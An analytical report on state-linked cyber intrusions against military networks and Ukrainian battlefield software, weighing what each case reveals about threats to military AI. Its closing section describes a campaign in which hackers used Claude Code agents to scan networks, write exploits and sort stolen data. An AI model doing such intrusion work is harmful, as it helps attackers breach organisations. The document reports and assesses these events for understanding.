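In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, agent.btz, spread through the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, confirmed the episode in Foreign Affairs in 2010 and blamed an unnamed foreign intelligence agency. Security researchers later found similarities between agent.btz and the tools of Turla, the FSB group. The Pentagon took about 14 months to clean its networks and set up Cyber Command partly in response. There is no public evidence that secrets got out. Files stolen from the closed networks would probably have had to leave on another drive.

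Chinese hackers targeted contractors to steal aircraft designs. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty to conspiring with two hackers in China to steal data on the C-17 transport aircraft and on American fighters. The hackers sent Su lists of the files they had found, he told them which ones to take, and he translated some of the contents. The case gives a rare view of what happens to stolen designs after they leave the victim's network, but it does not cover any use of them by engineers.

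None of these older cases is known to have involved a trained model. The table lists later cases, and no government has confirmed that hackers reached a classified network in any of them.

| Case | Network | Taken or disrupted | Who confirmed it | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Guard, 2024 | One state's Army Guard; classification not stated | Passwords, network diagrams, personal data | National Guard Bureau | Espionage, perhaps later access |
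| Dutch defence ministry, 2023 | Unclassified research network | List of user accounts | Both Dutch intelligence services | Espionage |
| Romanian Air Force, 2025 | Unclassified email | Dozens of mailboxes | Defence ministry | Espionage |
| Greek General Staff, 2024–26 | Email, reportedly unclassified | 27 or 28 mailboxes | Unnamed military sources | Espionage |
| US Air Force Cloud One, 2026 | Cloud platform; reportedly no classified systems affected | Unknown | Only anonymous sources | Unknown |
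| Guam, disclosed 2023 | Civilian infrastructure | Hidden access | US and allied agencies | Access for wartime |
| Viasat, 2022 | Commercial satellite network | Tens of thousands of modems | Viasat and several governments | Disruption |

### A state's National Guard network

The Army National Guard is a reserve force that US states use in emergencies and the federal government can call up for war. Salt Typhoon was inside the network of one state's Guard from March to December 2024. The Department of Homeland Security described the intrusion in a memo dated 11 June 2025, which was based on a Pentagon report and did not name the state. According to SAN's *‘Salt Typhoon’ hackers infiltrated National Guard, had 9 months of access*, a transparency group called Property of the People obtained the memo through a freedom of information request. The National Guard Bureau then confirmed the intrusion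 and said it had not prevented the Guard from carrying out its missions.

The hackers copied the network's settings and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four US territories. According to the memo quoted in Defense One (2025), this material included administrator passwords and network diagrams, which could help the group break into the other Guard networks. The hackers also took a map of locations in the state and personal data on Guard members.

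MeriTalk reports that Salt Typhoon had already used stolen configuration files to break into other networks. These files record how a router or firewall is set up, including who may connect to it, and often contain scrambled passwords. In 2023 and 2024 the group took 1,462 of them from about 70 government bodies and infrastructure operators, and at least one helped it get into a device at another US agency.

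The Daily Beast's headline, *Entire National Guard Network Compromised After Hack*, overstates the breach. The memo describes a break-in at one state's network and the theft of information about the others. It contains no evidence that the hackers used that information to enter a second state's network.

The theft looks like espionage, but Reuters reports that US officials allege Salt Typhoon is also positioning itself to paralyse infrastructure in a conflict. Guard units in some states help defend local utilities against hackers, so knowing their networks and staff would also be useful for such an attack. According to Security Magazine's *Salt Typhoon Hacks National Guard Systems* (2025), the Chinese embassy responded that the United States had failed to prove China was behind the group.

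The reported parts of the memo do not mention any AI system. They also do not identify the software the Guard ran on this network, so the omission is only weak evidence that the hackers found no AI system.

### The Dutch research network

The Dutch case is smaller but better documented technically. In February 2024 the Netherlands' military and civilian intelligence services, the MIVD and AIVD, announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into a defence ministry network in 2023. The MIVD said the armed forces used the network for unclassified research and development, although The Record described it as "secret" in its headline, *Dutch intelligence finds Chinese hackers spying on secret Defence Ministry network*. The network had fewer than 50 users, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Exploited FortiGate Flaw to Breach Dutch Military Network* (2024).

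The hackers entered through a known flaw in a FortiGate, an edge device that combines a firewall and a VPN gateway. They then installed malware that the Dutch named Coathanger, after a phrase in its code about hanging up a coat. The malware hid by intercepting the system functions that could reveal it. It also survived restarts and software updates, so installing the manufacturer's fix would not have removed it.

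Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Spies Hack Dutch Networks With Novel Coathanger Malware* reports that the hackers explored a Dutch Ministry of Defence research network and copied a list of user accounts. They got no further because the ministry had separated this network from its other systems. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers breached Dutch Ministry of Defense* quotes the Dutch services' report, which credits this separation with limiting the damage.

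The Dutch services think the hackers scanned for vulnerable edge devices on a large scale, got into whatever they could, and saved Coathanger for selected victims, so they may not have chosen this network in advance. In June 2024 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* that the campaign was far more extensive than it had first thought. The campaign involved at least 20,000 FortiGate devices, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers breached 20K+ FortiGate systems worldwide in Coathanger campaign*. Some 14,000 of those infections came before Fortinet, the manufacturer, disclosed the flaw. The victims included dozens of Western governments and many defence companies, but the Dutch did not know how many had Coathanger.

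Neither service has said what the researchers were working on. If their work included AI, the hackers might have seen some of it, but the Dutch have confirmed only the theft of the list of accounts.

### Military email in Romania and Greece

In early 2026, a hacking group tied to Russia left one of its servers open to the internet. Ctrl-Alt-Intel, a collective of British and American researchers, found logs of successful break-ins and thousands of stolen emails there. Reuters journalist Satter (2026) reviewed the data and counted at least 284 inboxes hacked between September 2024 and March 2026. Most belonged to Ukrainians, many of them prosecutors and investigators, but at least 67 belonged to the Romanian Air Force and 27 to Greece's General Staff.

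Romania's defence ministry confirmed the break-in the day the story appeared. It said it had discovered the attack in March 2025 and isolated it within 24 hours, and that staff used the accounts only for administrative work and public information. News outlets disagree about the numbers in its statement. Spotmedia's *Russian hackers target dozens of Romanian Army accounts* reports that several dozen addresses were targeted and about 30 further attempts failed, whereas Bursa's *Major security breach Romanian Air Force accounts hacked by Russian military hackers* reports that 30 accounts were compromised and the other attacks were repelled. The hackers' own logs are the better source for how many accounts they entered, because they had no reason to falsify them.

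The Greek General Staff did not answer Reuters' questions, but military sources told the Greek press that the emails were not classified. To Vima puts the number of Greek accounts at 28 and says the hackers forwarded all new mail from two of them to their own servers. They also stole the secret values that a phone app uses to generate login codes. This let them produce valid codes themselves, so changing only the password might not have locked them out.

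Even unclassified military email is useful to a spy. The Greek victims included defence attachés in India and Bosnia, and the stolen contact lists would make it easier to write convincing phishing messages to people with more sensitive jobs. None of the published details concerns AI.

Experts agreed on the country behind the campaign but not on the group, even though they had the hackers' own server to study. Ctrl-Alt-Intel attributes the campaign to the GRU group APT28. Matthieu Faou of the security firm ESET agreed that the hackers were tied to Moscow but could not verify that they were APT28. Feike Hacquebord of TrendAI disputed the link to APT28.

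### The Air Force's Cloud One

The recent reported break-in closest to a military AI system was at Cloud One, a US Air Force platform that combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company. No government has confirmed it on the record. In November 2026, three people told Reuters that hackers had entered the platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Air Force declined to comment on the security of specific systems. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had stolen anything or who they were, so the break-in cannot be attributed to China or Russia.

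One source said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the rest of a cloud platform. In theory, an intruder with this access could look up the status of aircraft or follow shipments of spare parts.

Cloud One also hosts Cloud-Based Command and Control, which combines air defence radar and other data from across North America. The Air Force has said the program uses machine learning to suggest courses of action to commanders, which would make it an AI-enabled defence system. Nobody has reported that the hackers reached it.

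A day later, an anonymous source gave the Associated Press a much milder account, calling the breach a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems and dating it to early 2026 (ABC News, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). Reuters' sources said people upgrading the platform had discovered it only within the past month or so. If both dates are right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for more than half a year.

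The Air Force responded to the breach by halting the move of new applications to Cloud One, blocking updates to existing ones and taking administrator rights away from some users, according to Reuters' sources. These measures suggest that it took the breach seriously, but they could also have been precautions against a small intrusion whose extent was still unclear.

Other American cases from 2026 are even harder to attribute. *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that an agency notified US military personnel in September that unauthorised users had opened files containing their personal information, but it does not name a culprit. Hackers also got into CIA and FBI systems that year.

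### Volt Typhoon and Guam

Guam, a US island in the western Pacific, has three military bases and would be important in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies announced that Volt Typhoon had hacked into critical infrastructure, including on Guam (Axios' *Chinese hackers hit critical U.S. infrastructure, intelligence agencies warn* (2023)). The networks were civilian, but the bases depend on some of the same services. TechRadar's *Guam's critical infrastructure is under attack*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the Guam Power Authority as a particular target and reports that some people on the island doubt the threat.

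In February 2024, US agencies and their partners confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had been in some networks for at least five years, as OODA Loop's *US Says China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers ‘Pre-Positioning’ for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024) also notes. They stayed hidden by using real accounts and tools already installed on the systems, a technique called "living off the land". This leaves little for a virus scanner to detect, and the activity recorded in the logs looks like an administrator's.

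The American argument that this is preparation for war rests mainly on Volt Typhoon's targets and on what the hackers did once inside. In the joint advisory, which Australia published as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the agencies write that neither is consistent with traditional espionage. They found the hackers collecting documents about industrial control equipment and, in one case, moving from the office network into a control system. They have "high confidence" that the group wants to be able to disrupt such equipment. TSA's *US and international partners publish cybersecurity advisory* (2024) adds that such attacks could "impede military readiness" in a crisis.

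This argument is strong for water and power utilities but weaker for telecoms companies on Guam. Ordinary spies would also want access to those companies, because their lines may carry the calls and data of people at the bases.

American officials have become more certain. In 2023 Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. By May 2026 an official web page stated that Chinese hackers had placed malware and access points that could "disrupt and destroy" American industrial equipment, according to The Washington Times (2026). The 2024 advisory was more careful, mostly describing hackers in office networks from which they might reach the equipment. Hackers who reach a control system still have to learn how to damage what it controls. Canada's cyber agency, which signed the same advisory, judged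 the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure to be lower.

A state may also prepare to disrupt an opponent's systems without planning to start a war. It may want the option in case war comes, or hope that the threat alone will deter the opponent. In 2019, for example, The New York Times reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning, although President Trump denied it.

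China gave its most detailed answer in 2024, when its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang. It accused US agencies of inventing the link to the Chinese state to win bigger budgets. The centre relied partly on internet addresses that appeared in research on both Volt Typhoon and the gang. That is weak evidence, since different groups can use the same hijacked routers and rented servers over time. The ransomware claim also doesn't explain why a gang would stay in a network for five years without demanding money.

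The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva had linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning, but the remarks were ambiguous and the only public accounts of them are anonymous. Semafor noted in August 2026 that Beijing still publicly denies hacking anyone.

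Preparation for wartime disruption best explains most of Volt Typhoon's known targets, but nobody outside China knows whether the group's access would work when needed or who would decide to use it. The agencies do not report that Volt Typhoon accessed any AI component. It would not need to do so to disrupt AI-enabled systems, because a base that lost power or communications could lose the use of them.

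### Viasat, 24 February 2022

Russia's attack on Viasat is the clearest case of disruption. Viasat, an American company, owned the KA-SAT network, which provided satellite internet to customers in Europe. Ukraine's military, intelligence and police units also relied on it, according to The National Interest's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications*.

In the early hours of 24 February 2022, as Russia's invasion began, several modems in Ukraine flooded Viasat's KA-SAT network with malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Many modems then disappeared from the network and could not reconnect, according to Viasat's account as summarised in BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*. The company found that intruders had entered through a badly configured VPN appliance, reached the part of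 the network that controls customers' modems, and sent ordinary management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect.

The satellite kept working. Viasat said the modems were not permanently unusable, although The National Interest describes permanent damage to tens of thousands of terminals. Viasat sent about 30,000 replacements because that was faster than repairing the modems. The attack also hit customers far from Ukraine, including a German company that lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project on cyber incidents, thinks this spill-over may have been unintentional.

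The evidence that Russia carried out the attack comes from several sources. The NSA, France's cybersecurity agency and Ukrainian intelligence all helped investigate it, according to Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. The security firm SentinelOne found the destructive program, AcidRain, and noticed similarities to VPNFilter, malware that experts widely attribute to Sandworm (EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident*). That resemblance alone would be weak evidence, but in May 2022 the European Union, Britain, the United States and other governments publicly blamed Russia, without publishing all of their evidence.

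It is less clear how much the Viasat attack hurt Ukraine's army. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) presents a loss of military communications as fact, but much of the early coverage relied on one remark by Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official. He told reporters in March 2022 that there had been "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war" (Communications Today's *Viasat digital breach caused massive comms outage in Ukraine*).

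That September, Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that the attack had not had a huge effect on military communications, because the army mainly used landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. In *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, Zetter checked her recording of the March press conference and found that Zhora had not mentioned the army there, although many readers took his September statement as a retraction. At the press conference, he was answering a French reporter's question about Ukrainian use of satellites, and the word identifying who used them is garbled on the recording.

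Zhora had a reason to play down the damage, but his later account is consistent with the course of the fighting, in which Ukrainian forces stayed coordinated and stopped the advance on Kyiv. The attack probably cut a link that some units used without crippling command as a whole. Ukraine has not published which units lost contact or for how long, so nobody outside its government can say much more about the effects.

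Public accounts of the attack mention only modems and the network that managed them, with no AI component. Within days Ukraine began receiving terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Ukrainian soldiers came to rely on them for the software they use at the front.

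## Attacks on battlefield software in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers get much of their information from software that runs on ordinary laptops, phones and Android tablets. Russian hackers have attacked these programs and their users throughout the full-scale war, and Ukrainian officials, allied governments and security firms have described many of the attempts. No other war has a comparable public record of attacks on modern command software.

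In the known cases the hackers wanted logins, messages and files. Nobody has publicly reported that they altered a trained model.

### What Delta and Kropyva do

Delta is Ukraine's best-known command-and-control system. It combines information from drones, satellites, surveillance cameras and electronic-warfare equipment to show commanders and soldiers where the enemy is. Ukraine reportedly used it to help sink the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, according to The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*. The Ukrainian military, quoted by Security Affairs, says Delta also helps to coordinate the defence forces.

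Kropyva has a narrower purpose. Artillery crews use it on tablets to see positions on a map and calculate how to aim their guns. It can do this with ordinary ballistic formulas, so it doesn't need a trained model.

Delta uses AI mainly to analyse drone video, since there is far more footage than people can watch. Ukraine's defence ministry said in early 2025 that its Avengers software, which works with Delta's video service, was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. This is the ministry's own figure, and it doesn't show how many detections were false alarms.

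Some Ukrainian attack drones also carry an AI model. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Russia is working on the same idea and has tested autonomous targeting on its Geran-2 attack drones, according to reports cited by TrendAI.

### Phishing for Delta logins

In August 2022 Russian hackers built a copy of Delta's login page, and one user entered their details. One of Delta's developers told The Record that the theft gave the hackers limited access to the system. Early that November, hackers took over the Instagram page of Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then the head of Ukraine's armed forces, and used it to announce the Delta hack. Russian propaganda presented the hack as proof that the system was insecure. Both sides agree that the hackers got in, but outsiders can't check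 how much that user was able to see.

The second attack came in December 2022, in the week Ukraine presented Delta at NATO headquarters. Hackers took over a defence ministry employee's email account and used it, along with messaging apps, to tell Delta users to update their security certificates. The messages carried a document that imitated a police intelligence digest and led to an archive on a fake Delta website. Victims who followed the instructions saw what looked like a certificate installation, while two pieces of malware collected documents, emails and browser data. Browsers often store passwords and login tokens, so the hackers could have used the browser data to enter Delta as legitimate users.

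A ministry spokesperson told The Record that her colleagues had stopped the attack at the preparation stage. The hackers had already sent their messages by then, so she presumably meant they had not got into Delta itself. The published statements give no number of infected computers. The Record first reported that hackers had breached Delta, then corrected this to say they had only targeted it.

Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, attributed the December attack to a threat cluster it calls UAC-0142, according to SecurityWeek. CERT-UA did not name a sponsor. Russia is the obvious suspect, but the public evidence of its involvement is mostly that it stood to benefit.

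A login key that works only on the genuine site could protect Delta's users against the August trick. It would help much less against the December malware, because a program on the user's computer can steal the token after login.

### Infamous Chisel and the captured tablets

In August 2023 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, announced that it had blocked an attempt by Sandworm, the GRU group, to break into the armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. The hackers wanted to know where Ukrainian forces were, what they were doing and how they were equipped. SBU investigators concluded that Russian forces had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and wanted to use them to get into the system and spread malware. A captured tablet may still have a working login, and other users may trust a message or file sent from it.

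The SBU found nearly ten malware samples. One could access devices connected to Starlink, according to The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets*. Such access would have been valuable because Ukrainian units often had no other connection at the front.

On 31 August, agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a technical analysis of the malware, NCSC's *Infamous Chisel* (2023). About once a day, the malware copied files from messaging apps, browsers, VPN programs and several Ukrainian military apps that the agencies did not name. It looked for configuration files every ten minutes and scanned the local network for other machines every two days. The agencies took the scanning as a clear sign that the hackers wanted to move on to nearby devices. The malware also gave the hackers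 hidden remote access to the tablet.

The malware needed full control of the tablet but could not gain it by itself, so somebody had to install it with special privileges. This fits the SBU's account because such an installation is easier with the tablet in hand, although hackers can sometimes do it remotely.

The agencies rated the malware's sophistication as "low to medium" and found that its makers had hardly tried to hide it. They suggest that hiding it may have been unnecessary, because many Android devices have no software to detect intruders. The SBU's technical report, however, described a strong effort at concealment, with some of the malware disguised as legitimate programs, including tools for people with poor eyesight. The two teams may have examined different parts of the same toolkit.

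Both blamed Sandworm. The NCSC also found that some components shared functions with VPNFilter, the older malware that resembles the program used against Viasat's modems.

It is less clear how far the operation got. The SBU said it had stopped the hackers in the planning phase. The British defence ministry, quoted in Ukrinform's *Russia trying to steal information from Ukrainian military through malware*, thought it "highly likely" that hackers had used the malware to try to steal military information. Both accounts could be right if Sandworm infected some tablets but never used them to get into the central system. No government has published the number of infected tablets or described any stolen files.

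### Signal accounts

Many Ukrainian soldiers use Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A user can link a second device, such as a laptop, by scanning a QR code with the phone, and both devices then receive new messages. In *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), Google reported that several Russia-aligned groups were increasingly abusing this feature.

Russian state hackers make a QR code that links the victim's Signal account to the hackers' device, and disguise the code as a group invitation or a security alert. If the victim scans it, the hackers get every new message as it arrives. They don't have to break Signal's encryption, because the app treats their device as one of the victim's own. One cluster, UNC4221, put the codes on pages that imitated Kropyva, according to The Record's *Russian state hackers spy on Ukrainian military through Signal app*.

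Sandworm helped Russian troops link the Signal accounts on captured devices to its own servers, which doesn't require tricking anyone. The hackers can then read a unit's group chats until the other members remove the captured soldier's account. The Hacker News reports that Sandworm also has a small program, WAVESIGN, that extracts messages from Signal's desktop version, probably for use on captured computers.

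A Google researcher told CyberScoop that about half of the Signal activity the company had seen came after someone had compromised the device. Advice about suspicious QR codes would not have helped in those cases. The better defence is for units to remove a missing soldier's accounts from every chat and system immediately, which is hard during a battle.

The method clearly works, but there is no public count of the accounts Russia has hijacked this way. Victims may not notice for a long time. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian hackers target Signal accounts in growing espionage effort* explains that Signal has no central system for flagging newly linked devices. Users can check the list of linked devices in the app's settings and remove any they don't recognise.

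The technique has spread beyond the battlefield. Another cluster that hijacks accounts through linking is UNC5792, which Google had seen target people in Moldova, Georgia, France and the United States by February 2026.

### Fake apps and drone companies

Soldiers often get apps and updates through chats instead of an official app store, so a fake version of a battlefield app such as Delta or Kropyva doesn't seem unusual when it arrives that way. The Hacker News's summary of Google's 2026 findings on the defence industry includes several such fakes.

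| Cluster | Disguise | What the hackers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| UNC4221 | Android app imitating Delta | Browser cookies, which can contain login tokens |
| UNC5114 | Update for Kropyva | Remote control of the Android device |
| UNC6096 | Delta-themed files sent over WhatsApp | Files, contacts and perhaps encrypted data from battlefield apps |
| UNC5125 | Website of a Ukrainian military AI company | Passwords and other data |

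UNC5125 focuses on front-line drone units. It used a Google Forms questionnaire to learn about possible drone operators, and sent malware through messaging apps to at least one operator in Ukraine. A questionnaire is an easy way to find out who flies drones, and the answers help the hackers write a convincing message.

The website imitating a military AI company offered an Android program that was modified banking malware. Of the known Russian operations in Ukraine, this one comes closest to military AI. But the hackers used the company's name to lure people who might want its product, and Google did not report a break-in at the company or an attempt to steal its models.

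Hackers also imitate drone suppliers outside Ukraine. The Russian cluster UNC5976 registered websites that looked like those of Western defence contractors. The figures on Google's map add up to 819 sites imitating 12 companies, most of them European, that work on aircraft, drones, precision munitions and reconnaissance systems. The cluster also sent files that connected the victim's computer to a server the hackers controlled, at an address chosen to look like a Ukrainian telecoms company's.

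*Battlefield innovation drives surge in cyber attacks on defence contractors* (Page, 2026) reports that UNC5976 has run phishing operations since January 2025 to capture logins and gain footholds. Google wrote more cautiously that the contractor websites were "possibly" meant to support the theft of logins. Registering a website is only preparation for an attack, and the hackers may never have used some of the 819 sites, so the total doesn't measure the number of attacks. It does show persistence, and the average of almost 70 sites per company suggests that the hackers expected defenders to block many of them.

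Hackers who breach a drone maker may find a way into the units it supplies, and they can also learn how its drones work and where it builds them. Page reports that pro-Russian hacktivists, who are politically motivated hackers outside the state's own services, have claimed attacks on Ukraine's drone operations and have used stolen information to map production sites. Their claims need particular caution because they largely seek publicity.

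### The first half of 2026

Russian groups were still using similar methods in 2026. TrendAI reports that APT28, which had also targeted weather data, sent messages whose content suggested they were meant for Ukrainian drone units. Gamaredon sent much of its phishing from hijacked government mailboxes, as the hackers who targeted Delta's users did in 2022. Gamaredon also changed the format of its malware almost every month, apparently because defenders had learned to recognise the previous one.

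A newer group, Laundry Bear, posed as charities offering generators and winter heating. It approached people through messaging apps and sent them to fake charity websites. Its messages and documents mentioned drone positions and warehouse stocks in Ukraine and neighbouring countries. TrendAI thinks the campaign may have been preparation for physical strikes as well as intelligence gathering. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Hackers also choose subjects that will appeal to their victims, so a document about drone positions may show whom the group wanted to reach more than what it hoped to find.

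APT28 has also deployed malware that queries a language model, but this malware uses AI without targeting AI systems. TrendAI does not describe a breach of Delta or an attack on the models in Ukrainian drones.

### The howitzer app

Security firms often show that Russian hackers wanted soldiers' data, but they rarely claim that a hack destroyed weapons. CrowdStrike made such a claim in December 2016 and had to withdraw much of it three months later.

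Yaroslav Sherstyuk, a Ukrainian artillery officer, wrote an Android app for crews of the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. It cut aiming time from minutes to under 15 seconds, and he told journalists that about 9,000 soldiers used it. *Danger Close* (CrowdStrike, 2016) reported the discovery of a copy of the app containing X-Agent, malware that CrowdStrike associated with APT28. According to the report, the hackers distributed this copy on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014 through 2016. The malware could read messages and obtain a phone's rough location, which might have helped Russian forces find the guns.

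CrowdStrike added that Ukraine had lost over 80 per cent of its D-30s in two years, a larger share than of any other artillery piece. It wrote that the malware "may have" helped with reconnaissance and contributed to the losses, but its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch went further in interviews, telling The Washington Post that the hackers were "helping the Russian military kill Ukrainian army personnel". The claim also mattered politically in the United States, because CrowdStrike had blamed the same group for hacking the Democratic Party, and Alperovitch presented the artillery case as further evidence that the group worked for Russian military intelligence.

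The loss figure was the first part of the claim to be discredited. *Skeptics Doubt Ukraine Hack, Its Link to DNC Cyberattack*, an article by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), traced it to Boris Rozhin, a pro-Russian blogger in Crimea. Rozhin had compared figures that he attributed to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute that estimates the strength of armed forces. They gave Ukraine 369 D-30s in 2013 and 75 in 2016, a fall of almost 80 per cent, and he treated the whole difference as losses.

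The IISS rejected this interpretation in a statement to VOA's *Think Tank*. One of its researchers explained that the institute had reassessed its estimates and now listed some guns under the airborne forces. Most of the fall had come before the fighting began in 2014. CrowdStrike had not asked the institute about the figures before publishing.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in January 2017 that its artillery losses were several times smaller than CrowdStrike claimed and had nothing to do with hacking. Sherstyuk called the report "delusional". Pavlo Narozhnyy, an adviser to the army who had supplied nearly 300 tablets with the app, said that no gunner he knew had told him of any D-30 losses, from hacking or any other cause. All three had reasons to defend the app or the army. The IISS later estimated that a substantial number of D-30s had been lost in combat, so Narozhnyy's contacts cannot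 have known about every loss.

Other objections concerned the malware. SecurityWeek's *Experts Doubt Russia Used Malware to Track Ukrainian Troops* reports that Jeffrey Carr, a cybersecurity consultant, pointed out that the malware did not use GPS. It could estimate a phone's position only from nearby mobile phone masts, which Carr considered too imprecise for tracking anyone, especially with Ukraine's poor coverage. Novotný's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)* notes that Russian forces would still have needed drones to find a gun's exact position.

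Carr also argued that perhaps no soldier had installed the infected copy, since every user had to get an activation code from Sherstyuk personally. That requirement makes a mass infection less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a soldier could have downloaded the infected copy from a forum and then asked for a genuine code. Narozhnyy accepted that hackers could in theory have modified the app.

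Carr's last objection was that X-Agent did not prove APT28's involvement, because other people had obtained its source code. CrowdStrike maintained that only APT28 used it, and later evidence favours that view. The July 2018 US indictment of GRU officers accused members of Unit 26165 of developing X-Agent and using it against the Democrats, but it did not cover the artillery app.

CrowdStrike revised its report on 23 March 2017, two days after VOA published the institute's statement. According to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017), CrowdStrike replaced the 80 per cent figure with a new IISS estimate that Ukraine had lost 15 to 20 per cent of its D-30s in combat. That estimate excludes the guns Russia captured from a naval infantry battalion in Crimea. CrowdStrike also deleted the comparison with other artillery and the sentence suggesting that the malware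 had contributed to the losses, but kept its main finding that APT28 had put malware into the app. The original announcement on its website still includes the 80 per cent figure below the correction.

There is good evidence that an infected copy of the app existed, and APT28 probably made it. Nobody has shown publicly that a soldier in the field used that copy, that Russia received a gun's location from it, or that this led to a strike. The 9,000 users had the genuine app, so that figure is not a count of victims. CrowdStrike examined the malware directly, but it took its figures for battlefield losses from a blogger's reading of another source's tables.

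### Hacking, jamming and strikes

Before the invasion, many Western observers expected Russia to launch all-out cyberattacks on Ukraine (Sherman, 2025, *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*). *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr, 2023) examines the gap between these expectations and what is publicly known to have happened. The attack on Viasat's satellite modems on the first day of the invasion came closest to what observers had expected, but even that doesn't seem to have crippled Ukrainian command.

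Jamming has large practical advantages over hacking as a way to stop an enemy from communicating. Russia's drone-based Leer-3 system can suppress wireless communications, locate transmitters and even send text messages to soldiers at the front, according to the National Security Archive's *Ukraine cyber chronology as of November 20 2022* (2022). The operators don't need a password or a captured tablet, and they can affect many devices in an area at once. In May 2023 researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. No known hack of Ukrainian military software has had an effect of that size.

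Jamming works only while the transmitter is on and within range, and the other side notices it immediately. A hijacked Signal account can provide information for months from anywhere in the world. It may also reveal what direction-finding equipment cannot detect, such as where a unit plans to move next week. Hacking is therefore more useful to the Russian army for finding targets and understanding plans than for breaking equipment. The APT28 campaign against aid shipments fits this pattern.

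Hacking has limited value even for finding targets at the front, because drones watch the area all day and stolen positions soon go out of date. Stolen locations of headquarters, depots and factories stay useful longer because these sites rarely move.

On-board AI makes jamming less effective in the last part of a drone's flight, because the drone no longer needs its pilot. If such drones become common, the software loaded onto them before take-off will be a more attractive target. To tamper with it, an attacker would have to reach the manufacturer, the update or the soldier who installs it, much as the hackers in the table tried to do with fake apps. So far there is no public case in which Russia has disabled Ukrainian drones this way.

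A supplier that controls access to a network can sometimes do more damage by cutting off users than a hacker can by breaking in. TrendAI observes that the weakness of Russia's own battlefield communications became more visible after Ukraine and SpaceX moved to cut off unofficial Russian use of Starlink.

These comparisons depend on what both sides choose to reveal. Ukraine tends to announce attacks after it has stopped them, because this reassures soldiers and allies, but it has good reason to hide a successful one. Russian hackers exaggerate small successes, such as the single stolen Delta login, when they want publicity, but say nothing when they are spying. The Baker Institute's *Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* made a related point about destructive attacks in 2022, noting that some may have stayed unknown because they failed or because Ukraine quickly repaired the damage.

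Survivors of a strike may not know whether hacking contributed to it. If Russian forces use a stolen message to target a command post, the survivors may blame a drone overhead or a local informer. The Russian officers who received the message would know, but they would lose their source if they told anyone.

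## Hackers' own use of AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious activity in some customer accounts. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it found and warned the organisations under attack. In November it attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but got into only a few.

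### GTG-1002 and its critics

The hackers chose the targets. A program built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, split the work into small tasks for several copies of Claude. These scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from scanning to breaking in, or to decide which data to take.

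The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is less precise than it sounds, because Anthropic did not explain how it measured the work. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the most important decisions. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The model also produced false results, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

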